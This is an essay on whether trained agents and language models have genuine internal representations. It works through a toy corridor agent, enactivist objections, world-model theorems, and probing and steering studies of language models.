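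A difference between h and the agent's target shouldn't count as a mismatch. The corridor agent in effect compares h with 0.8 at every step and keeps pushing until they agree. When h is 0.4, the difference means the agent hasn't arrived yet, and h may still be accurate.

Suppose the corridor agent also has a sensor that sets h to 1.0 whenever the agent touches the far wall in cell 5. If someone moves the agent from cell 3 to cell 4 while h is 0.6, it pushes right into cell 5 and h rises to 0.8. Without the sensor, it would eat there and get nothing. The sensor instead raises h to 1.0, so the agent pushes left, h falls to 0.8, and it eats the food in cell 4. The sensor doesn't help after a slip, because the agent stops in cell 3 and never reaches the wall.

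The agent has corrected an error, but it is doubtful that it has detected one. The sensor sets h to 1.0 regardless of its previous value, so it would respond the same way if a random push took the agent from cell 4 to cell 5 with h already correctly at 1.0. One could reply that a frozen agent makes no random pushes, and that an agent that starts in cell 1 with an accurate h never touches the far wall, so contact does reliably indicate a mistake. Gładziejewski allows a simple switch to register errors, and by that lenient standard the agent detects this one kind of error.

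A stricter design would calculate the difference, e = 1.0 − h, on contact with the wall and add it to h. The agent would behave as before, but e would be 0.2 after the disturbance and 0 after the random push. Other parts of the network could use e, for instance to rely less on h for a while. To tell the two designs apart in a trained network, we would have to alter h while keeping the sensor's signal the same, and look for a state that responds to the disagreement between them.

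Even the simple sensor helps settle what h is about. After a reset, h matches the agent's cell but no longer matches the number of pushes. If training kept the sensor's connection to h because these resets led to food, the claim that h merely counts pushes is very hard to defend.

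## Rule out explanations that need no representation

An agent that only reacts to what is in front of it can behave as though it were following an internal map. Even when we have found a state that corresponds to the environment and affects behaviour, a critic might explain the behaviour without mentioning what the state stands for. If that explanation accounts for everything the agent does, we have little reason to call the state a representation.

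### Acting without representations

In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built mobile robots from layers of simple reactions. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places. The robot had no central map. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) summarises Brooks's view as the claim that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at its surroundings again at any moment doesn't need a stored copy, which might be out of date. The agent that pushes right until it smells food works this way.

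Other critics treat an agent and its environment as a single system whose parts keep changing one another. The philosopher Tim van Gelder used the example of a steam engine's governor, which has two weighted arms that spin with the engine. As the engine speeds up, the arms rise and close a valve, which slows the engine. Van Gelder argued that equations for how the arms' angle and the engine's speed change together completely explain the engine's steady speed, without treating the angle as a representation of the speed.

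We can describe the corridor agent in the same way. If c is the number of the agent's cell, c − 5h stays at 0 as long as every push moves the agent. The agent stops pushing when h is 0.8, so it stops at cell 4. This explains the meal without saying that h stands for anything.

Radical enactivists, chiefly the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, object more to content than to inner states. Ramsey's challenge was to find a state that does a representation's job, but Hutto and Myin doubt that any basic perception or action involves states that are true or false. *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues, 2021) quotes their example of someone grasping a swirling leaf. Hutto and Myin describe such acts as directed towards objects "yet without representing them". Earlier grasps have shaped how the person responds to leaves, and the present grasp reactivates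 those responses. They could likewise say that training shaped the corridor agent to end up at the food, and that nothing inside it is true or false of cell 4.

### A reply from reinforcement learning

Rusanen and colleagues answer that enactivists have too narrow an idea of representation. Enactivists take the typical case to be a percept, a state that a stimulus triggers and that is supposed to match the stimulus, like the cells in a frog's eye that respond to flies. Reinforcement learning uses states of another kind. A program with a forward model, which predicts the result of each action, can choose the action with the largest value of

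Σ P(next state | present state, action) × V(next state)

In the corridor, each push reliably moves the agent. When the agent is in cell 3, the program compares the value of cell 4 (1) with the value of cell 2 (0.81) and pushes right. The agent hasn't reached cell 4 yet, so no stimulus from that cell has triggered the prediction. Rusanen and colleagues conclude that action control can involve representations that serve to find rewarding actions rather than to describe the world accurately. They allow that a fly, with few choices and short delays, may manage without such representations. *From Fly Detectors to Action Control* (2022) gives the same reply to radical enactivism.

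The reply refutes the idea that every representation is a percept. But it may show only that the designers' mathematics is representational. Astronomers' equations include a term for a planet's distance from the sun, but the planet doesn't represent that distance. Rusanen and colleagues strengthen this worry by saying that a forward model represents the algorithm's "synthetic" environment, the set of states its designers specified, rather than real hands and leaves. If the specification determines what the states stand for, the content seems to come from the designers.

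The answer depends on what the system computes. MuZero calculates imagined states and their values, and its choice of move depends on the results. The corridor agent has no unit for the value of cell 3, although the equations of reinforcement learning assign that cell a value of 0.9. So the argument from reinforcement learning works for a system in which we have found the relevant quantities doing what the equations describe, but not for every system that the equations fit. Finding those quantities makes the enactivist's case harder. Rusanen and colleagues say that an estimate of future reward, unlike a reward, can be correct or incorrect, since the reward that follows may be larger or smaller than estimated.

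### Carrying the agent to another cell

Suppose the smelling agent and the corridor agent have each pushed once and are in cell 2. Their behaviour so far has been identical. We now carry both to cell 3. The smelling agent pushes right once, smells the food in cell 4 and eats it. The corridor agent's h is still 0.4, so it pushes right twice and tries to eat in cell 5, where there is no food. Its failure is evidence of an inner state, because nothing in the corridor explains why it passed the food and stopped in cell 5.

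An agent that had memorised "push right three times, then eat" would also end up in cell 5, so we need more than one test.

| Agent | Carried from cell 2 to cell 3 | Second push goes left | Smell blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to smell | Eats the food | Eats the food | Never eats |
| Memorised sequence | Eats in cell 5 | Eats in cell 2 | Eats the food |
| Corridor agent | Eats in cell 5 | Eats the food | Eats the food |

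These tests rule out smell and habit but not the dynamical explanation. Carrying the agent changes c − 5h from 0 to 1, so the equations correctly predict that it will stop in cell 5. But they use the same relation between h and the cell as a representational explanation. The agent finds the food if c − 5h is 0 and misses it otherwise. For this agent, the dynamical description states the mapping precisely, and we can accept both explanations. The governor is different because its arms stop tracking the engine's speed as soon as someone disconnects them.

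An enactivist can also accept the result, since training did suit the agent's movements to a corridor in which nobody carries it. But that fact isn't enough to predict that the agent will stop in cell 5 and not in cell 3. For that, we need to know the value of h and how its values correspond to cells.

### Reaching a hidden goal without a map

Researchers often assume that finding a hidden place in an open arena, a classic test of navigation, requires a map. In *Visuospatial Navigation Without Distance, Prediction, Integration, or Maps*, Govoni and Romanczuk (2025) placed simulated agents in a square arena with four distinguishable walls and a hidden circular patch. The agents started at random positions, facing random directions. In the basic version, an agent saw along eight lines of sight and could tell which wall each line met, but not how far away the wall was. Its network was feedforward,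 so it kept no memory of earlier views.

The agents learned to reach the patch reliably. Some travelled in straight segments and turned sharply when two neighbouring corners appeared at particular angles. These turns lay along elliptical arcs across the arena and led the agents to the patch. Other agents looped and spun while drifting towards it. Travelling in segments worked best with 8 lines of sight and looping with 16, and at their best the two methods performed about equally well. Noise in the visual angles disrupted the agents that travelled in segments but not the ones that looped.

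When Govoni and Romanczuk added full information about distance, some agents, still without memory, went almost straight to the patch. A direct route to a hidden goal is therefore poor evidence of a stored map if the agent can see landmarks throughout the journey. An evolutionary algorithm, not reinforcement learning, trained these networks, but this matters little for what a network without memory can do.

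The agents in this experiment may still have had representations of some kind. On Shea's account, a state that responds to the angle between two corners might represent something about the agent's location, since the agent exploits a correlation between views and places. But these agents had nothing that could guide them in the dark, whereas the blind navigation agents had to remember the walls because they never saw them.

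### Foraging that looks planned

Reactions to what an agent currently sees explain less of its behavior when it sees only a small part of its surroundings. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg et al., 2025) trained agents to survive in a simulated world of 96 by 96 squares, where they saw only 9 by 11 squares at a time. The agents had to find food that ran out, drink, sleep and avoid predators, and they earned reward by keeping their health, food, water and energy above half. The layout was new in each episode. The main network had 512 recurrent units and was trained with a model-free method.

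The agents first explored in widening loops, then returned by direct routes to places where they had found food. They preferred places where they had seen more food and met fewer predators. They did much worse with a feedforward network, so they evidently relied on memory. A linear probe on the recurrent state could also predict an agent's position better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future.

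Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that behaviour resembling planning can emerge without an explicit world model. But being able to predict where an agent will be is weak evidence that it has a plan. The smelling agent plans nothing, yet if it is in cell 1 we can predict that it will be in cell 4 three steps later. A stronger test would be to change the recurrent state and see whether the agent goes somewhere else.

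The probe did better than chance only when the network was trained, in addition to reward, with a separate error signal to output its position relative to its starting point. Agents without this extra training performed worse in large arenas, but not in small ones. In small arenas, they may have stored their position in a form that a linear probe misses, or followed rules that don't require it. The extra training also offers a simple explanation of why the probe could recover positions relative to the start but not relative to the agent's own body.

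### A patchwork of local rules

A network might succeed by combining many rules, each of which works only in a limited range of situations. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that deep networks often do something like this. In a common type of feedforward network, each unit outputs either a weighted sum of its inputs or zero, whichever is larger. The whole network therefore divides its possible inputs into regions and applies a different linear formula in each one:

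f(x) = A_k x + b_k, if x is in region k

Training fits these formulas to examples, but the formulas may never combine into one general rule. Freeborn describes the usual result as a "patchwork of locally reliable regularities".

In one of Freeborn's examples, a network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. It trained on 60 per cent of the possible pairs and soon got nearly all of these right, while its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. Much later, its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. By then its outputs were organised around the sum of the two numbers. Its accuracy on the training pairs barely changed, so someone measuring only that could not have detected that the network had replaced case-by-case answers with a general rule.

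Freeborn's examples don't include agents trained by reward, but the same thing could happen in the corridor. An agent could learn to eat whenever its last three pushes were all to the right. It would find the food on ordinary runs. It would also find it if a random push left replaced its second push, because three pushes right would then take it from cell 1 to cell 4. But if the push left replaced its third push, it would go back to cell 2, push right three times and eat in cell 5. An extra rule could fix this case, and with enough such rules, the agent would match the corridor agent on every run in training without keeping track of its place.

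We could tell the two agents apart by testing them on combinations of pushes that training never included. The corridor agent copes with any combination that doesn't press it against a wall, because it uses the same quantity for all of them. A patchwork can still contain representations. For example, a network might track its position accurately in one part of its environment and rely on fixed reactions in another. We should then claim a representation only for the part where the tests succeed.

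### A theorem about agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues prove that any agent able to reach a sufficiently wide range of goals must have learned a world model, whatever its architecture or training. This seems to remove the need to test each network.

They assume an environment with finitely many states, where the agent can reach any state from any other and the effects of actions have fixed probabilities. The agent observes the state fully and follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as part of its input. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching cell 3 and then cell 4, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate.

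Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of estimates of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They show how to obtain an estimate P̂ from the policy, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If a push works 80 per cent of the time and the failure rate is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.06 of the true probability when n is 101 and within about 0.006 when n is 10,001.

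The proof works by giving the agent choices between two outcomes. Suppose an agent that can see its cell has to try pushing right from cell 3 ten times, returning to cell 3 after each try. Its first action commits it to a goal, which is at most r successes if it pushes left and more than r if it pushes right. With r at 7, the chance of more than seven successes is about 68 per cent, so a good agent starts by pushing right. With r at 8, the chance of at most eight successes is about 62 per cent, so it starts by pushing left. We can infer from this switch that the push works about eight times in ten. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, but the error shrinks as the number of tries grows.

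This method uses only the agent's choices, so it works even if we can't examine the network. Richens and colleagues tested it on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the average error of the extracted model still fell as the agents mastered deeper goals.

The theorem doesn't cover the corridor agent, which has only one goal. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action need not learn a world model, even if it always picks the best action.

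### A model in the policy or a state inside the agent

Richens and colleagues prove that a general agent's policy must contain information about how the environment works. They present this theorem as evidence against Brooks's hope that such agents could avoid learning a model. But a model that we can recover from a policy need not be an inner state that the policy uses.

Suppose an engineer works out the best first action for each choice about the ten pushes and stores the answers in a table. The entry is "push right" for r from 0 to 7 and "push left" for r from 8 to 10. We can infer the figure of roughly 80 per cent from where the entries change, but no entry stands for it and the agent never looks it up. Altering the entry for 7 would change only that choice. If the agent instead stored the number 0.8 and calculated its choices from it, changing the number to 0.5 would alter its choices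 for 5, 6 and 7 together, and would also affect its choices for other goals that depended on the same push.

Richens and colleagues accept this limit, saying they prove the existence of a model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use". They add that the model must be encoded in the network's activations, since these determine the policy. But we recover the model by comparing the agent's responses to many goals, and the network's activations on any one occasion need not contain the whole model.

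*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" surprisingly ambiguous, and the ambiguity affects what the theorem establishes about the agent. The theorem shows that someone who can observe enough of the agent's choices could build a world model. If a world model has to be an inner structure, the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses one.

There is still a practical argument for an inner model. The number of possible goals grows so quickly with depth that no network could store a separate answer for each. An agent that could handle them all would probably need to calculate its answers from something more compact, such as estimates of the probabilities. But this argument isn't part of the proof, which uses a much smaller set of goals that a table might cover.

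### Replies to the theorem

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or observe their environment incompletely. The extension implies that a sufficiently successful agent's policy must contain the probabilities even if all states look the same to the agent.

Cifuentes explains that an agent can achieve the goals in the proof without knowing how to navigate. After its first action, it can move at random and will eventually complete the required number of tries, because taking a long time isn't penalized. It only needs to judge which outcome is more likely. So the theorem's agents can succeed without the kind of inner map that researchers look for in navigation experiments. If the goals concerned what the agent observes instead of the true states, even a perfect agent might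 need no knowledge of the environment.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that real agents meet the original assumptions. They prove that if an agent's choices depend only on the present state and the goal, and the agent is less than optimal, it will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently deep goal. For example, an agent with 95 per cent of the best possible chance of achieving a sub-goal has less than half the best possible chance of achieving it 14 times in a row.

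Lu and colleagues therefore assess one transition at a time: one action in one state and one possible result. If the agent does well on goals that depend only on that transition, its choices yield an accurate estimate of that transition's probability. At depth 100, their upper bound on the error was 0.67 per cent, compared with 5.31 per cent from the earlier theorem. Their method requires the true probability or a good estimate of it, so it can check an agent against a known environment.

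In a maze with 625 states, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at transitions that had passed this check, but it often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed it. This resembles Freeborn's patchwork, in which knowledge is reliable in some places but not others. However, the researchers had given the agent a world model built from samples of the environment, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would produce one.

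Lu and colleagues also prove that when an agent does badly on a set of goals, we can construct a false model of the environment under which its policy would count as successful. We should therefore be careful about explaining an agent's mistakes by a wrong inner map, because some wrong map may fit the mistakes even if the agent has no map at all.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) comes closer to showing that an agent needs particular inner states. It proves that an agent with low average regret (the shortfall from the best possible performance) on certain prediction tasks must have a memory that distinguishes situations that call for different predictions. MuZero needed different states for cells 3 and 5 of the corridor for a similar reason. Such a proof shows that the memory must carry certain information, but we would still have to find out how it does so and what its states are about.

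The theorems also differ in what they count as a model. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces this line of work to the good regulator theorem of 1970, whose stated conclusion is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the older theorem proves only that, under strong assumptions, such a regulator has a deterministic policy. That policy could be to take the same action in every state, which would hardly count as a model.

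### Representation as a useful gloss

Even if we have excluded simple reactions, memorised sequences and patchworks, and found that an agent's success depends on a state like h, we could still hold that calling h a representation is only a convenient way of speaking. The philosopher Frances Egan argues that a computational theory explains a mechanism by identifying the mathematical function it computes. In her view, what we would ordinarily say a state represents is a gloss that helps us see why computing that function is useful in the agent's surroundings. For the corridor agent, the function is adding pushes to the right and subtracting pushes to the left, and the gloss is that the agent keeps track of its cell.

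Richmond defends a related position, methodological nominalism, taking no stance on whether there is any such property as being a representation and claiming only that we can understand why representational explanations work without settling this. For instance, the activity of place cells correlates with both an animal's location and the direction it is about to take, but neuroscientists say that the cells represent location. Richmond thinks that singling out the relation to location helps scientists construct causal models.

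*Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, by Pesonen, proposes a compromise that keeps representations but judges them by their adequacy for a purpose rather than their truth. Scientific models are often so simplified that they are literally false, yet they support useful inferences, and mental models may work the same way. Pesonen also observes that the radical rejection of representation has had little influence on research into higher cognition.

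If content were only a gloss, we could still make all our predictions about the corridor agent, because they follow from the rule for h and the layout of the corridor. But we could no longer say that the agent itself is mistaken when it eats in cell 5. Its h would be wrong under the gloss "place" and right under the gloss "pushes", and our purposes would decide which gloss to use. Correct representation would no longer explain success, and whether an AI system had misrepresented its situation would depend partly on the interests of the person making that claim.

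One reason to resist this conclusion is that, as Shea points out, the errors a false state causes should make sense in light of its content. Suppose an agent uses h to decide when to drink in cell 2 and when to eat in cell 4. If we carry it from cell 1 to cell 2 at the start, it tries to drink in cell 3 and to eat in cell 5. Saying that h is one cell behind explains both mistakes and lets us predict how any other action that relies on h will go wrong.

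A defender of the gloss view can reply that the two errors simply have a common cause. They do, but that cause produces errors of this size and direction because training fitted both actions to the same relation between h and the cell. This relation is a fact about the agent and its history, so it limits what content we can assign to h, even if we may be free to avoid the word "representation".

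## Apply the tests to language models trained by reinforcement

Unlike the Sokoban network, which learned everything from reward, a large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, learns from a vast amount of text before it receives any reward. To judge what its inner states are for, we need to know what each stage of its training changed.

### From predicting text to earning reward

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, it predicts each token in a huge collection of texts from the tokens before it, and backpropagation changes its weights to reduce

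L = −Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t in the text. L is small when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens people wrote.

Developers usually continue with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good responses. Reinforcement learning typically follows, where the state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the reward often comes only when the response is complete.

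In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model rates highly, while a penalty keeps it fairly close to its earlier behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the same kind of comparisons without a reward model.

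In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer and assign the reward. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training on such rewards, has the model write several answers to each question and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. Developers also train models to complete tasks with tools. The model writes a command, such as a database query, reads the result as text, and receives a reward if it completes the task.

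### What each stage selects

On Shea's theory, an inner state's function depends on which outcomes the feedback stabilised. Williams shows how these outcomes can differ between stages of training. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still write "Warsaw". Completing "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would then be a success for a model trained only to predict text, but a failure for one trained to give true answers.

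Suppose, similarly, that a language model learns from written accounts of runs in the corridor. Tracking the writer's cell helps it predict the next word, so pretraining could produce a state that tracks the cell. But if many writers tried to eat in cell 5, the model would learn to reproduce their mistake, which would count as success in pretraining. Now suppose that developers reward the model only for runs that end with food. The state that tracks the cell could stay unchanged while later layers learned to use it to choose where to eat.

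That state would then function to help get food as well as to predict text. But a state doesn't gain a new function just by persisting through reinforcement, because the penalty for departing from earlier behaviour also preserves states that do nothing to earn reward. We therefore need evidence that the rewarded behaviour depends on the state.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a case of reuse. They studied a model that writes out its reasoning and sometimes backtracks, abandoning one line of thought for another. In the original pretrained model, they identified a direction, a fixed pattern of activations that researchers can add to a network's state. Adding it made the reasoning model backtrack, but not the pretrained model. The reasoning model had learned by imitating text from another model that was trained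 by reinforcement, so this case shows that later training can reuse an old state, but not that reward caused the reuse.

### Whether preference training reaches the world

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether the states of a model trained on text can be about anything besides text. They require that a state carry information about something in the world and that training have selected it for carrying that information.

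They think the first requirement is easy to meet. People who write about the world are in causal contact with it, so their texts carry information about it. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium and have only learned about it from others, but we can still have thoughts about it.

For the second requirement, they rely mainly on preference training. If judges rank pairs of responses only by truthfulness, DPO makes the more truthful responses more likely. Inner states that help the model give true answers then persist because they carry information about the facts. These states can meet the requirement even if the model sometimes makes mistakes, because training gave them a standard of correctness that depends on the world.

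The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd for such a marginal procedure to determine whether a model has content, when pretraining already produces most of the model's abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are separate matters, because simple organisms have states with content and a system could produce impressive output without any. This answers Grindrod's objection, but it doesn't resolve a harder problem that Coelho Mollo also raised in the ESPP talk, which is that these models may represent only what people say about the world.

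In preference training, the facts affect the reward only through the judges' opinions. If the judges hadn't heard about Kraków, they would reward "Warsaw". We rejected the idea that h counts pushes because pushes affected reward only through the agent's cell. By the same reasoning, a language model's states would represent what judges believe. But we treated a rat's relief at reaching a platform as feedback rather than as what its states represent, and a judge's approval might be feedback in the same sense.

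The choice between these readings should depend on what the judges did. If they checked the answers, the truth of an answer explains their approval, and it is reasonable to say training selected for truth. If they went by how convincing an answer sounded, training selected for convincing answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière's example avoids this difficulty because it assumes the judges rank responses by truthfulness.

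Training on checkable answers and tool tasks is less open to this worry. A program that fails its tests gets no reward, however good it looks to a human reader. A model that books a flight through a simulated airline's database succeeds only if the right entry appears there. Such training can give a model's states functions that concern numbers, programs or databases, much as DQN's training gave its states functions that concern a simulated game. This doesn't show that the states the same model uses to answer questions about Polish geography have functions of this kind.

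Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more cautiously, that pretraining can sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so tracking the situation can be a more efficient way to predict text than memorising descriptions. They think this is most plausible in limited domains with strict rules, such as board games. They also argue that adding a camera or a robot body doesn't help by itself. One robot used a language model to break instructions into steps, but the robot's successes and failures never changed the model's weights, so they gave the model's states no new functions.

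### Capitals and the words that go with them

Researchers have found many structural correspondences between language models' activations and the world. For example, words for similar colours produce similar activations, and researchers can use a probe to decode a city's latitude and longitude from the activations its name produces. Williams points out that a model may owe its success instead to a correspondence between its activations and how people use words. The use of colour words mirrors the relations among colours, so a model that mirrors this use will also mirror the colours.

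Williams therefore asks two questions about any such correspondence. The first is whether later processing responds to the relations among the inner states. For example, if a person's neurons differed slightly in colour, those differences might match something in the world, but nothing in the brain would respond to them. The second is whether the model's success depends on how well the relations among its inner states match the world.

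An experiment on capital cities offers evidence about whether models use relations between activations in their processing. When a model answered that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, some of its layers added a particular vector to the activations for "Poland". Researchers extracted this vector and added it when the model was about to name a different country, which tended to move the output towards that country's capital, such as Beijing for China. The intervention often raised the capital's rank among the possible outputs without making it the top choice, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect. So some models seem to use a relation between activations, though less reliably than the successful examples suggest.

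To answer the question about success, Williams proposes changing the relations among a model's activations in two ways. One change would make them fit real country-capital pairs more closely, and the other would do the same for the pairs of words that occur together most often. The two sets of pairs differ in cases such as Australia, whose name probably appears more often with Sydney than with Canberra. If the first change improves performance more, the model is exploiting a correspondence with the world.

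We also have to judge a predictive model's performance by whether its output is probable, and that of a model trained to be truthful by whether its output is true. A model trained only on prediction might still exploit a correspondence with real capitals. For instance, it might imitate a writer who is bad at geography by starting from the true answer and then changing it.

Williams discusses an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023) that comes close to this test. They moved the activations for a city away from the values that matched its real coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming the city's country. But the models were trained only on prediction, and Chen and colleagues judged them by whether their answers were true. They also didn't compare this effect with the effect of disrupting the activations' match with word statistics. The experiment is good evidence that the models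 use these activations, but poor evidence that the activations represent geography.

### Tables, boards and formats

Yetman asks whether language models represent anything, leaving open what they represent. The main alternative to representation is that a model works like an enormous look-up table, matching each input to a stored output. Such a table should fail on inputs unlike any in its training data.

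Yetman's central case is Othello-GPT, a small network of the same type as a language model. Other researchers trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or any depiction of the board. In the original experiment, 99.99 per cent of its moves were legal. When the researchers retrained it without a quarter of the possible games and tested it on the full range, 99.98 per cent were legal.

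Yetman accepts that good performance on new games doesn't settle whether Othello-GPT represents the board. A collection of local rules could also handle many new positions. Later work gives stronger evidence. A linear probe could read from the network's activations whether each square was empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When researchers changed a square's owner in the activations, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Yetman concludes that Othello-GPT does represent the board, and that representations drive some of the behaviour of language models, while memorised text drives some of the rest.

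There may be no single answer to what carries the content. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, argues that one network can contain several kinds of vehicle in several formats. A token's number in the vocabulary is a mere label, whereas directions in the activations can vary in step with what they represent. The distances between activations may carry content too, because the network's attention heads compare them. For the activations x_i and x_j at two positions in the text, a head calculates a score

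s_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d

where W_Q and W_K are learned weights and d is the length of the two vectors being compared. The higher the score, the more information the head carries from position j to position i.

For Mallory, a structural representation needs an operation of this kind, which acts on the relations between vehicles. A recurrent network that compresses everything into one state lacks such an operation. By that standard, h would be an analogue representation at most, because its values match the order of the cells but the corridor agent never compares the values for different cells.

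### Before and after reinforcement

Comparing a model before and after reinforcement should show whether reward creates new states or changes how the model uses old ones. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained three small language models with GRPO to play noughts and crosses. Before training, the models chose the best move at most 8 per cent of the time, even when forced to answer in the required format. After training, they chose it 27 to 76 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the setting.

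Nagar and Tan examined the activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as combinations of a few features. They then used an F-statistic to measure how well several properties of the board separated along the main axis of variation. An F-statistic is high when groups differ from each other much more than members of the same group do. These are the figures for the best model at its twelfth layer.

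| Property | Before reinforcement | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 |
| How far the game has progressed | 274 | 2,330 |
| Strategic situation, such as having to block | 82 | 194 |
| Which boards are rotations or reflections of each other | 26 | 12 |

Nagar and Tan conclude that reinforcement neither added nor removed information about these concepts but changed which ones dominate. They think the models learned to rely on what the prompt already states rather than to reason about strategy. The behaviour partly supports this, since the models chose corresponding moves on mirrored or rotated boards little more than half the time. But on positions with at least five legal moves, the best model found a best move 63.6 per cent of the time, compared with 39.2 per cent for random legal moves, so something in the network must distinguish good moves from bad ones.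 The small network with a simple and a difficult feature showed that a state can matter a great deal while accounting for little of the variation.

The same study shows that a model can contain information without using it. Probes at every layer could perfectly separate boards that can occur in a real game from boards that can't, yet the models played on the impossible boards as if they were normal.

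Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probes with answers in six pretrained models and their fully trained versions. One task was to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Laubrock scored the answers by sensitivity:

d′ = z(rate of "AI" answers for AI texts) − z(rate of "AI" answers for human texts)

The function z converts a rate to a position on the normal curve. A score of 0 means the answers don't distinguish the two kinds of text, and a negative score means they tend to label them the wrong way round. Probes separated the texts well, but the answers didn't, and the later training lowered the answers' sensitivity by 0.34 on average. If a model had called half of each kind of text "AI", a fall of that size could mean that it now called only 37 per cent of the AI texts "AI", and still half of the others.

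With negated statements, the later training had the opposite effect. In every model, probes could detect almost perfectly whether a statement was true, but several pretrained models answered badly, and the later training corrected them. So in both tasks, the later training mainly changed how the model used information it already had.

We would expect this if reinforcement puts old states to new uses, but reinforcement may not be the cause. Two of the models had saved versions from every stage of training, and in both the change in authorship judgements came during supervised fine-tuning. We therefore can't determine the effect of reward by comparing only the first and last versions of a model.

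Two other studies isolate the effect of reinforcement better but reveal less about what the networks represent. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared the text that models write before and after training on checkable answers. The two versions mostly chose similar tokens. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's choices into the original model's text raised accuracy to the trained model's level, and the reverse substitution removed the gain. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) measured the strength and variety of activity along the networks' internal connections, which doesn't show what the activity represents. Both increased after reinforcement on mathematics, but the changes after DPO were weak or inconsistent.

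A finding of no change can be just as hard to interpret. In a preliminary run for *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), models trained only by reinforcement had activations almost identical to those of the original models, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 (1 means the same direction). A probe fitted to the original model worked just as well on the trained one. The researchers left these models out of the main study because a model that has barely changed can't show whether a probe still works after a model changes.

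### Reading and steering the choice of a tool

Tool use offers a clearer link between inner states and action, since a model either calls a tool or doesn't. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) averaged the activations for a few requests that needed each tool, then used the difference between two averages to push a model from one tool towards another. Across eight models, the models called the chosen tool in 56 to 78 per cent of the pairs of tools held back for testing, though the method worked less reliably with real software. The researchers also compared the direction given by this difference with one that only raised the score of the tool's name, and concluded that the activations capture part of the choice before the final layer.

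Other researchers changed whether a model calls a tool at all. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026), strengthening one direction in each of five models raised the rate of calls from near 0% to near 100%, and the models still mostly picked a suitable tool. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) traced the origin of such a direction and found that the long instructions given to an agent create a general tendency to call tools, which the meaning of a particular request can suppress.

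These experiments pass the test of use, but the content they support is directive, roughly "call a tool". It is harder to establish that the model represents a description, such as "this request needs a tool". *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that a linear probe could detect whether a tool was needed even when the model failed to act accordingly. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) changed a model's behaviour by steering along the direction for calling a tool, but its evidence about the direction for need was only correlational. According to *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found the directions for need and action nearly at right angles in the late layers, so the two may be separate inside the network.

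None of these experiments compared models before and after reinforcement, so they can't show that reward gave the states their functions. When a model uses tools, it is also less clear where to look for the vehicle of a representation. In a blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content in such systems belongs to the language model, to a planning module or to the whole loop of model, memory and tools. They suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories.

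### Compared with game-playing agents

The function of an internal state is harder to identify in a language model than in a game-playing agent. The corridor agent has one reward and one training history, whereas a language model's states may have persisted because they helped it predict text, imitate examples, win human approval or complete a task. Reinforcement on checkable answers and tool tasks reduces this difficulty, because we can say exactly which outcomes earned reward.

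Attention gives language models an advantage on structural resemblance, since it lets them use relations between states directly. But it is harder to establish what those relations match than it is in a game, where we can move the food and leave everything else alone. With a language model, the world and the descriptions of it nearly always change together, so we have to look for exceptions such as Sydney.

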